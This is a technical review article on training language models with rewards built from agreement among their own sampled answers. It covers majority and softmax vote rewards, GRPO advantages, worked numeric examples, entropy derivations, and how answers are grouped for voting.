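# Rewarding a language model for agreement among its sampled answers

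## Sampled answers, votes and policy-gradient training

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After it has learned from a large body of writing, developers often train it further to solve problems in mathematics, science or programming. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The checker normally compares the model's answers with a list of correct ones, called labels. A newer family of methods uses no labels. The model answers the same question many times, a short program counts how often each answer occurs, and training rewards the frequent ones.

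Researchers are interested in this substitute because labels are hard to obtain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, note that expert-written reasoning and purpose-built checkers take much human effort and often do not generalise well. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, add that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in a specialised field. Questions without answers are plentiful, and training could use all of them, including those nobody has yet solved, if agreement among a model's own answers could stand in for correctness. But He and colleagues found that such training works when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness, and fails badly when it does not.

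### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches its length limit. The resulting response is called a *sample*. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, which gives each action its probability, is the model itself. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that the model with parameters (adjustable numbers) $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$.

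The software draws tokens at random, so the same question yields different responses. The *sampling temperature* controls how much they differ. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and repeated runs give the same text. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, so less likely tokens come up more often. In code generation, the differences range from a renamed variable to a different algorithm, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026).

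The word "temperature" has a second use in this field. The *vote temperature* applies to the counts of finished answers and sets how sharply a reward favours the most frequent answer over the others. It doesn't affect how the model writes those answers, so a researcher can set it independently of the sampling temperature.

Counting votes requires each sample to end in an answer short enough to compare. A small program called an answer extractor picks out that answer. For arithmetic problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the first number after the words "The answer is". The reasoning before it is ignored, so two samples that reach 108 by different routes count as the same answer. The need for comparable answers is also the main limit on where voting applies. Jiang and colleagues note that voting suits arithmetic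 and multiple-choice questions, where answers match exactly, but not translations or summaries, where no two responses are alike.

A model's answer distribution for a question gives each answer the total probability of all responses that end in it. *Uncertainty* means the spread of this distribution. A model whose samples are spread over ten answers is more uncertain than one that gives the same answer every time. A model with low uncertainty can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake in every sample.

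### Voting as a way to choose an answer

Majority voting over samples began as a way to get a better answer out of a finished model, with no training at all. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 under the name self-consistency. They drew 40 samples per question, extracted the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and returned the most frequent one:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

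The *vote count* of answer $a$ is the number of samples that give that answer, and its *vote share* is the vote count divided by the total number of samples. The answer with the most votes is the *majority answer*, even if its share is below one half.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) give a favorable example in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. A family orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four main courses at 20 dollars each, and tips 20 percent of the total. Two of three samples add an 18-dollar tip to the 90-dollar bill and arrive at 108. The third leaves the appetizer out of both the bill and the tip and arrives at 96. The majority answer is 108, which is correct.

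Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The gain was much smaller for a weak model, the 20-billion-parameter UL2, which went from 4.1% to 7.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the usual explanation, which is that there are many ways to get a question wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct answers match. This assumption about a model's errors can be false for any particular question.

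Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by its sample's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference to accuracy (74.1%, against 74.4% for plain counts), because the model gave its samples similar probabilities whether they were right or wrong. They also found that vote share correlated strongly with accuracy across GSM8K questions, and suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. However, a high vote share on a single question doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

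Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. *Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single sample, which researchers usually estimate by averaging over several. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *Maj@k* is the accuracy of the majority answer among $k$ samples. Suppose four samples give 108, 96, 96 and 96, and 108 is correct. Pass@1 is then one quarter, pass@4 is one and maj@4 is zero. To estimate pass@k with less noise, researchers draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ contains at least one of them. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the formula:

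$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all questions. With four samples of which two are correct, pass@2 is 5/6, since only one of the six possible pairs contains two wrong answers.

Pass@k measures how often a model could find the right answer if someone else could recognise it, and it favours varied samples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the best sampling temperature for one small model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Maj@k needs no outside judge, but it levels off sooner, because extra samples stop changing the result once the most common answer is clear. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports that voting reached 97% of its eventual accuracy with 16 samples on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while pass@k kept rising.

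### From choosing an answer to training on it

Voting takes a lot of computation because the model must generate dozens of responses to every question. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested at the end of their paper that the model could be trained on the voted answers, so that it would do as well with a single response.

Huang and colleagues carried this out later in 2022. They drew 32 samples per question from the same PaLM model, kept every response that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce those responses. They used no correct answers, and they noted that the majority answer was "not necessarily a correct answer". Single-response accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that voting had achieved before training. Voting with the trained model reached 82.1%. After training, the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2,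 which Huang and colleagues believed was because the model's outputs had become less varied.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also trained on the losing answers. For each question, they paired a response that gave the most frequent answer with one that gave the least frequent, and trained the model to prefer the first. They dropped questions where the top answer had less than half the votes (they call this threshold $\tau$, which here is not a temperature). They also weighted each pair by the margin of votes between its two answers, so that narrow wins counted for less. After two rounds, Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, went from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K. A comparable method that used correct answers reached 64.3%, and their rerun of the fine-tuning method of Huang and colleagues reached 56.7%. Here too the answers became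 less varied, so much so that Prasad and colleagues had to draw extra samples at a higher sampling temperature to find answers to reject.

In 2025 several groups began using the vote itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) both use the *hard majority reward*, which gives a sample 1 if its answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The main difference from earlier work is that the vote is repeated at every step with the current model's answers, so the target changes as the model does. Huang and colleagues took the vote once and then trained on a fixed set of responses, and Prasad and colleagues took it again for each of two rounds. Repeating the vote can help, because a better model produces better majority answers, and Zuo and colleagues reported large gains on mathematics benchmarks.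 It also creates a feedback loop, which *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes as self-reinforcing, since each update changes the answers that determine the next reward.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly relies on policy-gradient updates. In words: draw some samples, make those that earned more than expected more likely, and make those that earned less than expected less likely. For a *group* of $G$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one question $x$, the update direction is

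$$g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log probability of sample $i$. $A_i$ is the sample's *advantage*, its reward relative to the expected reward on that question. A positive advantage makes the sample more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The training program then moves the parameters a small step along $g$.

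When the reward depends only on the response, as with a list of correct answers, policy-gradient training moves the model towards a higher average reward, and subtracting a fixed baseline from the rewards does not change the average direction of the updates. A vote reward also depends on the other samples in the group. The update formula of Zuo and colleagues treats the majority answer as a fixed label, so each step moves the model towards whichever answer currently has the most votes.

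An older algorithm, PPO, estimated the expected reward with a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the group's own average and named the result group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, their mean $\bar r$ and their standard deviation $s$, the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

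Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so that $A_i = r_i - \bar r$.

Suppose four samples give the answers 108, 108, 96 and 90. The hard majority reward is 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 without dividing by the standard deviation, and +1, +1, −1 and −1 with the division. These values are the same whether or not 108 is correct. A *gold reward*, which gives 1 only to samples that match the known correct answer, would produce the same values if 108 is correct, but would give only the third sample a positive advantage if the correct answer is 96.

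| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 and −0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.25 and −0.75 | +0.58 and −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | no update |

The two versions give questions different weights. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for rewards of 0 and 1 the update equals a contrast between rewarded and unrewarded samples, multiplied by $s$ with the division and by $s^2$ without it. In a group of eight with seven rewarded samples, the multiplier is about 66% of its value for an even split with the division, and about 44% without it. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias towards questions that are too easy or too hard. The textbook *Reinforcement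 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a drawback of removing it, since questions with only a few correct samples may be the ones worth learning from. The difference can be slight in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on a model with about one billion parameters. The version without the division scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard one, so its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs.

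That debate concerns gold rewards. When the reward comes from a vote, a lopsided group is one in which nearly all samples agree, and the division gives such groups extra weight whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

Unanimous groups give no update under either reward. Bay and Yearick calculated that with gold rewards and groups of eight, 44% of groups would give no update on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems. In many of these groups every answer is wrong, so the gold reward does not change the model. But under the hard majority reward, if the eight wrong answers differ, one still comes out ahead and the update makes it more likely.

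Most training recipes add a *regulariser*, which is a term added to the main objective to keep some other quantity in check. The common one in GRPO penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model before training:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model moves. That argument does not apply to votes, which come from the model and change as it changes. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* keeps a different regulariser, which favours more varied output, to slow the narrowing that repeated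 voting causes.

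## The softmax reward over vote counts and what its temperature does

The hard majority reward depends only on which answer got the most votes, so the winning samples get the same reward whether the votes split 15 to 1 or 7 to 4 to 3 to 2. The softmax vote reward also depends on how many votes each answer got. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Larger numbers get more weight, and a temperature sets how much more. Here the numbers are the vote counts or their logarithms, and each sample's reward is the weight of its answer.

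One training step on one question runs as follows:

1. The current model writes $G$ responses to the question.
2. The answer extractor takes the final answer from each response.
3. A counting program puts equivalent answers together. This leaves $M$ distinct answers with vote counts $n_1, \dots, n_M$.
4. The softmax turns the counts into weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ that sum to one.
5. Each sample receives the weight of its answer as its reward, so seven samples with the same answer all get the same reward.
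6. The training program turns the rewards into advantages and updates the model, as with any other GRPO reward. The update acts on the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer.

The program treats the rewards as fixed numbers during the update, so it ignores how a change in the model would change the counts.

A response with no readable answer needs its own rule. If the program counted "no answer" as an answer, it could become the majority answer for a model that often ran into its length limit. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026), which uses a different graded vote reward, gives such responses no positive reward. The program can also count more samples than it trains on. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) computed rewards and advantages over 32 responses, then drew 16 of them at random for the update.

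### Raw counts and log shares

There are two natural ways to fill in step 4. The first applies the softmax to the raw counts, with vote temperature $\tau$:

$$w_a = \frac{\exp(n_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(n_b/\tau)}$$

The second applies it to the logarithms of the vote shares $f_a = n_a/G$, with sharpening exponent $\alpha$:

$$w_a = \frac{\exp(\alpha \log f_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha \log f_b)} = \frac{f_a^{\alpha}}{\sum_b f_b^{\alpha}}$$

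Both sums run over the distinct answers. The exponent $\alpha$ acts as an inverse temperature, so a high $\alpha$ corresponds to a low $\tau$. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form in a method called FREIA, where the weights are one part of a more complicated reward. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also put log shares in a softmax, together with scores from a trained judge.

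The ratio of two answers' softmax weights depends on the difference between their vote counts when the softmax uses raw counts, and on the ratio of those counts when it uses log shares. For example, 7 votes against 4 and 4 votes against 1 are both leads of three votes. Raw counts give a weight ratio of $\exp(3/\tau)$ in both cases, while log shares give $1.75^{\alpha}$ in the first and $4^{\alpha}$ in the second.

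This difference matters most when a researcher changes the group size. If the group grows from 16 to 32 to 64 samples and the shares stay the same, the log-share weights do not change, but the raw counts and the gaps between them double each time. With shares of 7/16, 4/16, 3/16 and 2/16 and $\tau = 5$, the count-based weight of the majority answer rises from 0.42 to 0.61 to 0.87. Keeping the same weights at a different group size therefore requires scaling the vote temperature $\tau$ in proportion to $G$. The log-share form is easier to compare across experiments.

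With $\alpha = 1$ the log-share weights are the vote shares, since those already sum to one. This is the frequency reward, which two groups introduced without using a softmax. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, cluster the sampled responses by meaning and give each response the reward $|c|/G$, where $|c|$ is the size of its cluster. They call the method EMPO, for entropy-minimized policy optimization, and He and colleagues classify it as "soft majority voting". Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *TTRV*, apply the same reward to vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

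Singh and colleagues argue that the hard majority reward gives "a misleadingly strong but potentially wrong reward signal" when the model is uncertain. In their view, the frequency reward does not discard minority reasoning, because it still gives less common answers some reward. Their argument is about rewards, but the update depends on advantages, and a positive reward can still produce a negative advantage. The worked example below shows that this usually happens for minority answers.

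### What happens at low and high temperatures

As $\tau$ falls towards zero, or $\alpha$ grows without limit, the leader's weight goes to one and the other weights go to zero, which gives the hard majority reward. *Certified Self-Consistency* (2025) offers a reason to single out the leader. If the model's answer distribution is the only evidence and all errors are equally bad, the most probable answer is the best guess, though the model's probabilities may be wrong.

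Ties are the one exception to this limit. If two answers share first place, each gets half the weight, whereas a hard reward goes to only one of them. If a group of eight samples gives eight different answers, the hard majority reward still promotes one of them. The softmax gives each answer a weight of 1/8 at any temperature, so the advantages are zero and the model does not change.

At the other end the two forms part ways. With raw counts and a large $\tau$, $\exp(n/\tau)$ is close to $1 + n/\tau$, and the weights become

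$$w_a \approx \frac{1}{M} + \frac{n_a - G/M}{M\tau}$$

As $\tau$ grows, the second term vanishes and all answers get the same weight. One might expect training to stop, because equal rewards give no update. In standard GRPO it doesn't. The constant part drops out when the program subtracts the mean, and what remains is proportional to the vote count. The division by the standard deviation then removes the small factor $1/(M\tau)$:

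$$A_i \;\to\; \frac{n_i - \bar n}{s_n} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{s_f}$$

Here $n_i$ and $f_i$ are the vote count and vote share of sample $i$'s answer, bars denote averages over the group, and $s_n$ and $s_f$ are the standard deviations. The right-hand side is the standardised advantage of the frequency reward. With counts 7, 4, 3 and 2 and $\tau = 50$, the four weights lie between 0.240 and 0.265, but the advantages are 1.09, −0.46, −0.96 and −1.44, almost the same as the frequency reward gives.

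This result depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, the variant that only subtracts the mean, gives the majority answer an advantage of 0.011 at $\tau = 50$, against 0.133 under the frequency reward. Without the division, raising the temperature has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, except that the factor $1/(M\tau)$ shrinks the updates more for questions with many distinct answers.

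The limit can also fail in standard GRPO. Training programs usually divide by $s + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the counts above, the standard deviation of the weights is about $0.49/\tau$ when $\tau$ is large. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the standard deviation equals $\epsilon$ near $\tau = 4{,}900$, and the advantages there are half their normal size. As $\tau$ grows further, $\epsilon$ dominates and the advantages go to zero.

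The log-share form has a similar limit. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, its weights also become equal, but standardising them gives nearly the same advantages as a reward of $\log f_a$. In the limit, the advantages for the same four counts are 1.01, −0.23, −0.87 and −1.78.

Several related methods use a softmax with a temperature over something other than votes, and their limits differ:

- Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, apply it to rewards from a checker and use the result in place of the usual advantage. A high temperature gives the ordinary centred reward on a smaller scale, and a low one gives all the weight to the best-scoring samples.
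- Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, apply it to the model's stated or measured confidence in each response and then add up the weights for each answer. Their high-temperature limit is the plain majority vote, while in the softmax vote reward the majority answer takes everything at a *low* temperature.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, set a temperature for each question from the majority answer's vote share, but use it to reweight pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

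### A worked group of sixteen samples

Every row of the table below uses the same group of sixteen samples, which give four distinct answers with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes. The rows run from the frequency reward to the hard majority reward, and the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Weights of the four answers | Standardised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Log shares, $\alpha = 1$ (frequency reward) | 0.438, 0.250, 0.188, 0.125 | 1.08, −0.45, −0.95, −1.46 |
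| Raw counts, $\tau = 5$ | 0.423, 0.232, 0.190, 0.155 | 1.11, −0.59, −0.96, −1.27 |
| Log shares, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.628, 0.205, 0.115, 0.051 | 1.11, −0.61, −0.97, −1.23 |
| Log shares, $\alpha = 4$ | 0.872, 0.093, 0.029, 0.006 | 1.13, −0.78, −0.94, −0.99 |
| Raw counts, $\tau = 1$ | 0.930, 0.046, 0.017, 0.006 | 1.13, −0.84, −0.91, −0.93 |
| Hard majority reward | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.13, −0.88, −0.88, −0.88 |

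The majority answer's weight more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but its advantage rises only from 1.08 to 1.13. In this group, a softer reward hardly weakens the push towards the majority answer, but it does change how the other answers share the penalty. Under the hard majority reward, all nine losing samples get −0.88. Under the frequency reward, the runner-up gets about half of that, and the rarest answer gets well over one and a half times as much.

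If the majority answer is wrong and the runner-up is correct, the frequency reward does less damage than the hard majority reward, though it still makes the correct answer less likely. It does more damage than the hard majority reward if the correct answer ranks third or fourth. Whether graded rewards protect correct minority answers therefore depends on how close to the top those answers usually rank.

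Under the frequency reward, an answer has a positive advantage when its vote share exceeds $\sum_b f_b^2$, the average reward in the group, so a runner-up can have one too if it is close enough to the leader. With counts 7, 6 and 3, the runner-up's share is just above this average, and the advantages are 0.77, 0.09 and −1.98. With $\alpha = 2$, the runner-up's advantage falls slightly below zero, to −0.04. Under the hard majority reward it is −0.88, although one changed sample could have made the top two answers tie.

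Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a softer reward does mean a smaller step. The majority answer's advantage is 0.13 under the frequency reward, 0.27 with $\alpha = 2$, 0.46 with $\alpha = 4$ and 0.56 under the hard majority reward, about four times as large as under the frequency reward. Two experiments with the same vote temperature are therefore hard to compare if only one of them divides by the standard deviation.

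In standard GRPO, the temperature has no effect when the rewards in a group take only two values, because the standardised advantages then depend only on how many samples have each value. A 5-to-3 vote gives +0.77 to the five and −1.29 to the three at every positive $\tau$ or $\alpha$, exactly as the hard majority reward does. The temperature matters only when a group has at least three different vote counts, and a group of eight samples can have at most three (for example 5, 2 and 1).

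The same holds for a very weak majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives the winner's standardised advantage under the hard majority reward as

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

where $f$ is the winner's vote share. This is 1.13 for 7 votes out of 16, as in the table, but 2.65 for 2 votes out of 16. A few samples with little support can therefore have a large influence on the update. If the other fourteen samples all give different answers, the softmax vote reward also produces 2.65, whatever its temperature. A softer vote does not solve this problem, because the division by the standard deviation restores the size of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues deal with scattered votes by leaving such questions out. They set an upper and a lower threshold on the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, and train only on questions in between. The lower threshold is there because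 a model could otherwise earn reward by repeating an answer it is already confident about, right or wrong.

### Why the reward lowers uncertainty

The softmax vote reward makes the answer distribution more concentrated at every positive temperature. For the log-share form, one can derive exactly which measure of uncertainty the reward lowers.

Suppose the group is large, so that the vote shares match the model's answer probabilities $p(a)$, and hold the reward fixed at its current value during the update. The average update direction, before any division by the standard deviation, is

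$$g = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta p(a), \qquad R(a) = \frac{p(a)^{\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)^{\alpha}$$

By the chain rule, $p^{\alpha}\,\nabla p$ equals $\nabla p^{1+\alpha}$ divided by $1+\alpha$. Therefore

$$g = \frac{1}{(1+\alpha)\,Z}\; \nabla_\theta \sum_a p(a)^{1+\alpha}$$

The factor in front is a positive number, so the update moves the model in the direction that raises $\sum_a p(a)^{1+\alpha}$. This sum is smallest when all answers are equally likely and largest, at one, when a single answer has all the probability. It is also the core of the Rényi entropy, a family of uncertainty measures with an order $q$:

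$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\log \sum_a p(a)^q$$

When $q = 1+\alpha$, the factor in front of the logarithm is $-1/\alpha$, so increasing the sum lowers the entropy. Subtracting the mean reward does not change the direction of the average gradient, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the gradient for each question.

The frequency reward, with $\alpha = 1$, raises $\sum_a p(a)^2$, the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. In the worked group this is about 0.30. For very large $\alpha$, only the probability of the most likely answer matters, and the hard majority reward raises that probability. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$. This fits the earlier result that the standardised reward then acts like $\log f_a$, the reward that lowers Shannon entropy directly.

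Zhang and colleagues say that EMPO "approximately" minimises semantic entropy, the Shannon entropy over clusters of answers with the same meaning. More precisely, the derivation shows that with many samples their reward lowers the Rényi entropy of order two. The two measures usually fall together, since both fall when probability shifts from rare answers to frequent ones, but Shannon entropy gives rare answers more weight.

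The raw-count form does not correspond to a known entropy in this way. If $\tau$ grows in proportion to the group size, so that $G/\tau$ equals a constant $c$, the update raises $\sum_a \exp(c\,p(a))$, which also increases as probability concentrates on fewer answers. If $\tau$ stays fixed while the group grows, the reward turns into the hard majority reward.

The derivation covers one update on one question. Repeated updates change $p$ and therefore the reward, and updates on other questions can move the same parameters in other directions. The derivation also uses the model's true answer probabilities, while a real group of 8 or 16 samples gives only a noisy estimate of them. Within those limits, it shows that raising the temperature is not enough to make the softmax weights preserve uncertainty. To use them as a regulariser for that purpose, a researcher would have to give them a negative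 sign, so that frequent answers earn less.

### Adding the vote to another reward

So far the vote has been the only reward. It can also serve as a second term beside a main reward $r_i$, such as a gold reward or a score for correct formatting:

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda\, w_{a_i}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the vote term. In this use, a high temperature does switch off the raw-count form, because the program divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Most of that deviation comes from the main reward, so the division no longer magnifies the tiny differences between the weights.

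If the runner-up is correct in the example with counts 7, 4, 3 and 2, the gold reward alone gives advantages of −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. Adding raw-count weights at $\tau = 50$, with $\lambda = 0.5$, barely changes them, giving −0.57, 1.73, −0.59 and −0.60. Adding vote shares with the same $\lambda$ gives −0.44, 1.71, −0.73 and −0.81. The two terms therefore have clearly different effects when added to a gold reward, although they led to nearly the same update as sole rewards.

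A less obvious problem arises when the main reward is the same for the whole group. For example, if all sixteen samples are wrong, each gets a gold reward of zero, so their rewards differ only through $\lambda w_{a_i}$. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes $\lambda$, and the samples get the full advantages from the table however small $\lambda$ is, unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates. Leaving out the division avoids this, as does computing the main advantages first and adding a small vote term afterwards.

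An entropy term for the whole group has the opposite problem, because it has no effect. Singh and colleagues add one to their frequency reward:

$$R_i = f_{a_i} - \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_a f_a \log f_a$$

Singh and colleagues describe the added term as a control on diversity that gradually consolidates the model's answers. But $H$ is the same for every sample in a group. In the worked group it is 1.28, so with $\lambda = 1$ every reward and the mean fall by 1.28, and the standard deviation and the differences from the mean don't change. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out this cancellation. Singh and colleagues use the GRPO advantage, so the frequency reward alone would give the same updates. Their reward lowers uncertainty only through its frequency part.

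Entropy does affect training if it enters the calculation in another way. Zhang and colleagues use it to select questions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SEED-GRPO, which multiplies the advantages by a factor that shrinks as the entropy of the answers grows. This factor changes the size of the update, so it does not cancel. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a baseline that puts the entropy of the token probabilities into the training objective, with a coefficient of 0.001. The gradient of that term passes directly through the probabilities and does not depend on a comparison between samples.

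### FREIA's group confidence

FREIA uses the softmax weights to decide *whether* to reward agreement. Huang, Shi and colleagues first compute the log-share weights and then a measure they call group confidence:

$$C_G = 1 - \frac{H(w)}{\log M}$$

$H(w)$ is the Shannon entropy of the weights and $\log M$ is the largest value it can have with $M$ distinct answers. Group confidence is zero if all answers have equal weight and approaches one if a single answer dominates. They set it to one when the group is unanimous. The reward of sample $i$ is then

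$$R_i = C_G \cdot \mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat a) + (1 - C_G)\cdot \tanh(-\log w_{a_i})$$

where $\hat a$ is the majority answer. The first part is the hard majority reward. The second part, which they call exploration, is larger for rarer answers, and the function $\tanh$ keeps it between zero and one. Like Singh and colleagues' entropy term, $C_G$ is the same for the whole group. It does not cancel, because it multiplies quantities that differ between samples.

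Huang, Shi and colleagues work through a 5-to-3 vote in which the five are wrong and the three are correct. With $\alpha = 2$ the weights are 0.74 and 0.26, and group confidence is only 0.17. The wrong majority earns 0.41 and the correct minority 0.72, so the update favours the correct answer, whereas the hard majority reward would have favoured the wrong one. The formula contains no information about which answer is correct, so the method relies on the assumption that narrow majorities are not worth reinforcing. If the five were correct and the three wrong, the rewards would be the same and the update would favour the wrong answer.

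The vote does not need to be very lopsided for the majority to win again. At 6 to 2 the majority earns 0.58 and the minority 0.46. The number of distinct answers matters too, as the counts 7, 4, 3 and 2 show. There the formula gives rewards of 0.58, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.73, so the majority answer earns the *least*. The standardised advantages are −1.08, 0.42, 1.08 and 1.34, nearly the mirror image of those under the frequency reward. (FREIA then rescales the positive and negative advantages by separate factors, which changes their size but not their sign.)

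In FREIA, unlike in a plain softmax vote reward, the sharpening exponent $\alpha$ sets how large a lead the majority needs before the method reinforces it. With a high $\alpha$, even a narrow lead produces high group confidence, and FREIA behaves like the hard majority reward. Huang, Shi and colleagues argue that with $\alpha = 1$, common answers keep earning a large exploration reward and the model revisits known solutions. They chose $\alpha = 2$, which did best in their tests.

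### Counting free text and code

All of these rewards depend on step 3, in which the program decides which answers are the same. This step can go wrong even with short mathematical answers. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$, which are equal but written differently. A program that compares text counts them as two answers, while a symbolic checker, which does the algebra, counts them as one.

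Such an error can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the answers with 4 and 3 votes in the worked group are these two expressions, so the correct counts are 7, 7 and 2. Under the frequency reward, samples with the split answer should have an advantage of +0.38, but the counting error gives those in the 4-vote group −0.45 and those in the 3-vote group −0.95.

Free-text answers rarely match exactly. Zhang and colleagues use text patterns to group mathematical answers, but for general questions they use a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It compares two final answers, ignoring the reasoning that led to them, and decides whether each implies the other. It does not judge whether an answer is correct, but its mistakes still affect the reward because it can put equivalent answers in separate groups or merge different ones.

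Jiang and colleagues score translations and summaries without grouping them. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a response's score is its average similarity to the others. They first discard everything outside the largest cluster of similar responses, because outliers can distort the average. This score generalises the vote share. If similarity were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, a response whose answer has $n$ votes out of $G$ would score $(n-1)/G$, which is its vote share minus a constant that cancels in the advantage. They used the scores to choose preferred and rejected responses, but note that the scores could also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

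Programs can be compared by their outputs. Huang, Shi and colleagues count two database queries as the same answer if they return the same results. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, run every sampled program on a set of test inputs, without access to the correct outputs, and discard programs that crash or time out. They consider it too brittle to group programs only if they agree on every input, because one unusual input can split a group of otherwise identical programs. They instead score each program by how many outputs it shares with the others across all inputs, and take the highest-scoring program as the consensus. In training, a program earns 1 if its outputs match those of the consensus and 0 otherwise, so partial agreement helps determine the consensus but earns no partial reward.

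The experiments also included a version that builds the target from the most common output for each input separately. This target can combine behaviour from several programs, so it may not fully match any sampled program. If it doesn't, every program earns 0 and the group gives no update.

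## Statistical theory: when the most frequent answer is likely to be correct

Every vote reward starts by counting the answers in a small group of samples. The most frequent answer is an estimate of the *mode*, the answer the model is most likely to give. This estimate can mislead training if the group picks an answer other than the mode, or if the mode itself is wrong. Drawing more samples makes the first error less likely but does not affect the second.

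### How many samples it takes to find the mode

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. The *margin* is the gap between them, $\delta = p_1 - p_2$. For $G$ independent samples and $M$ possible answers, *Certified Self-Consistency* gives the bound

$$\Pr(\text{majority answer} \neq \text{mode}) \;\le\; (M-1)\, e^{-G\delta^2/2}$$

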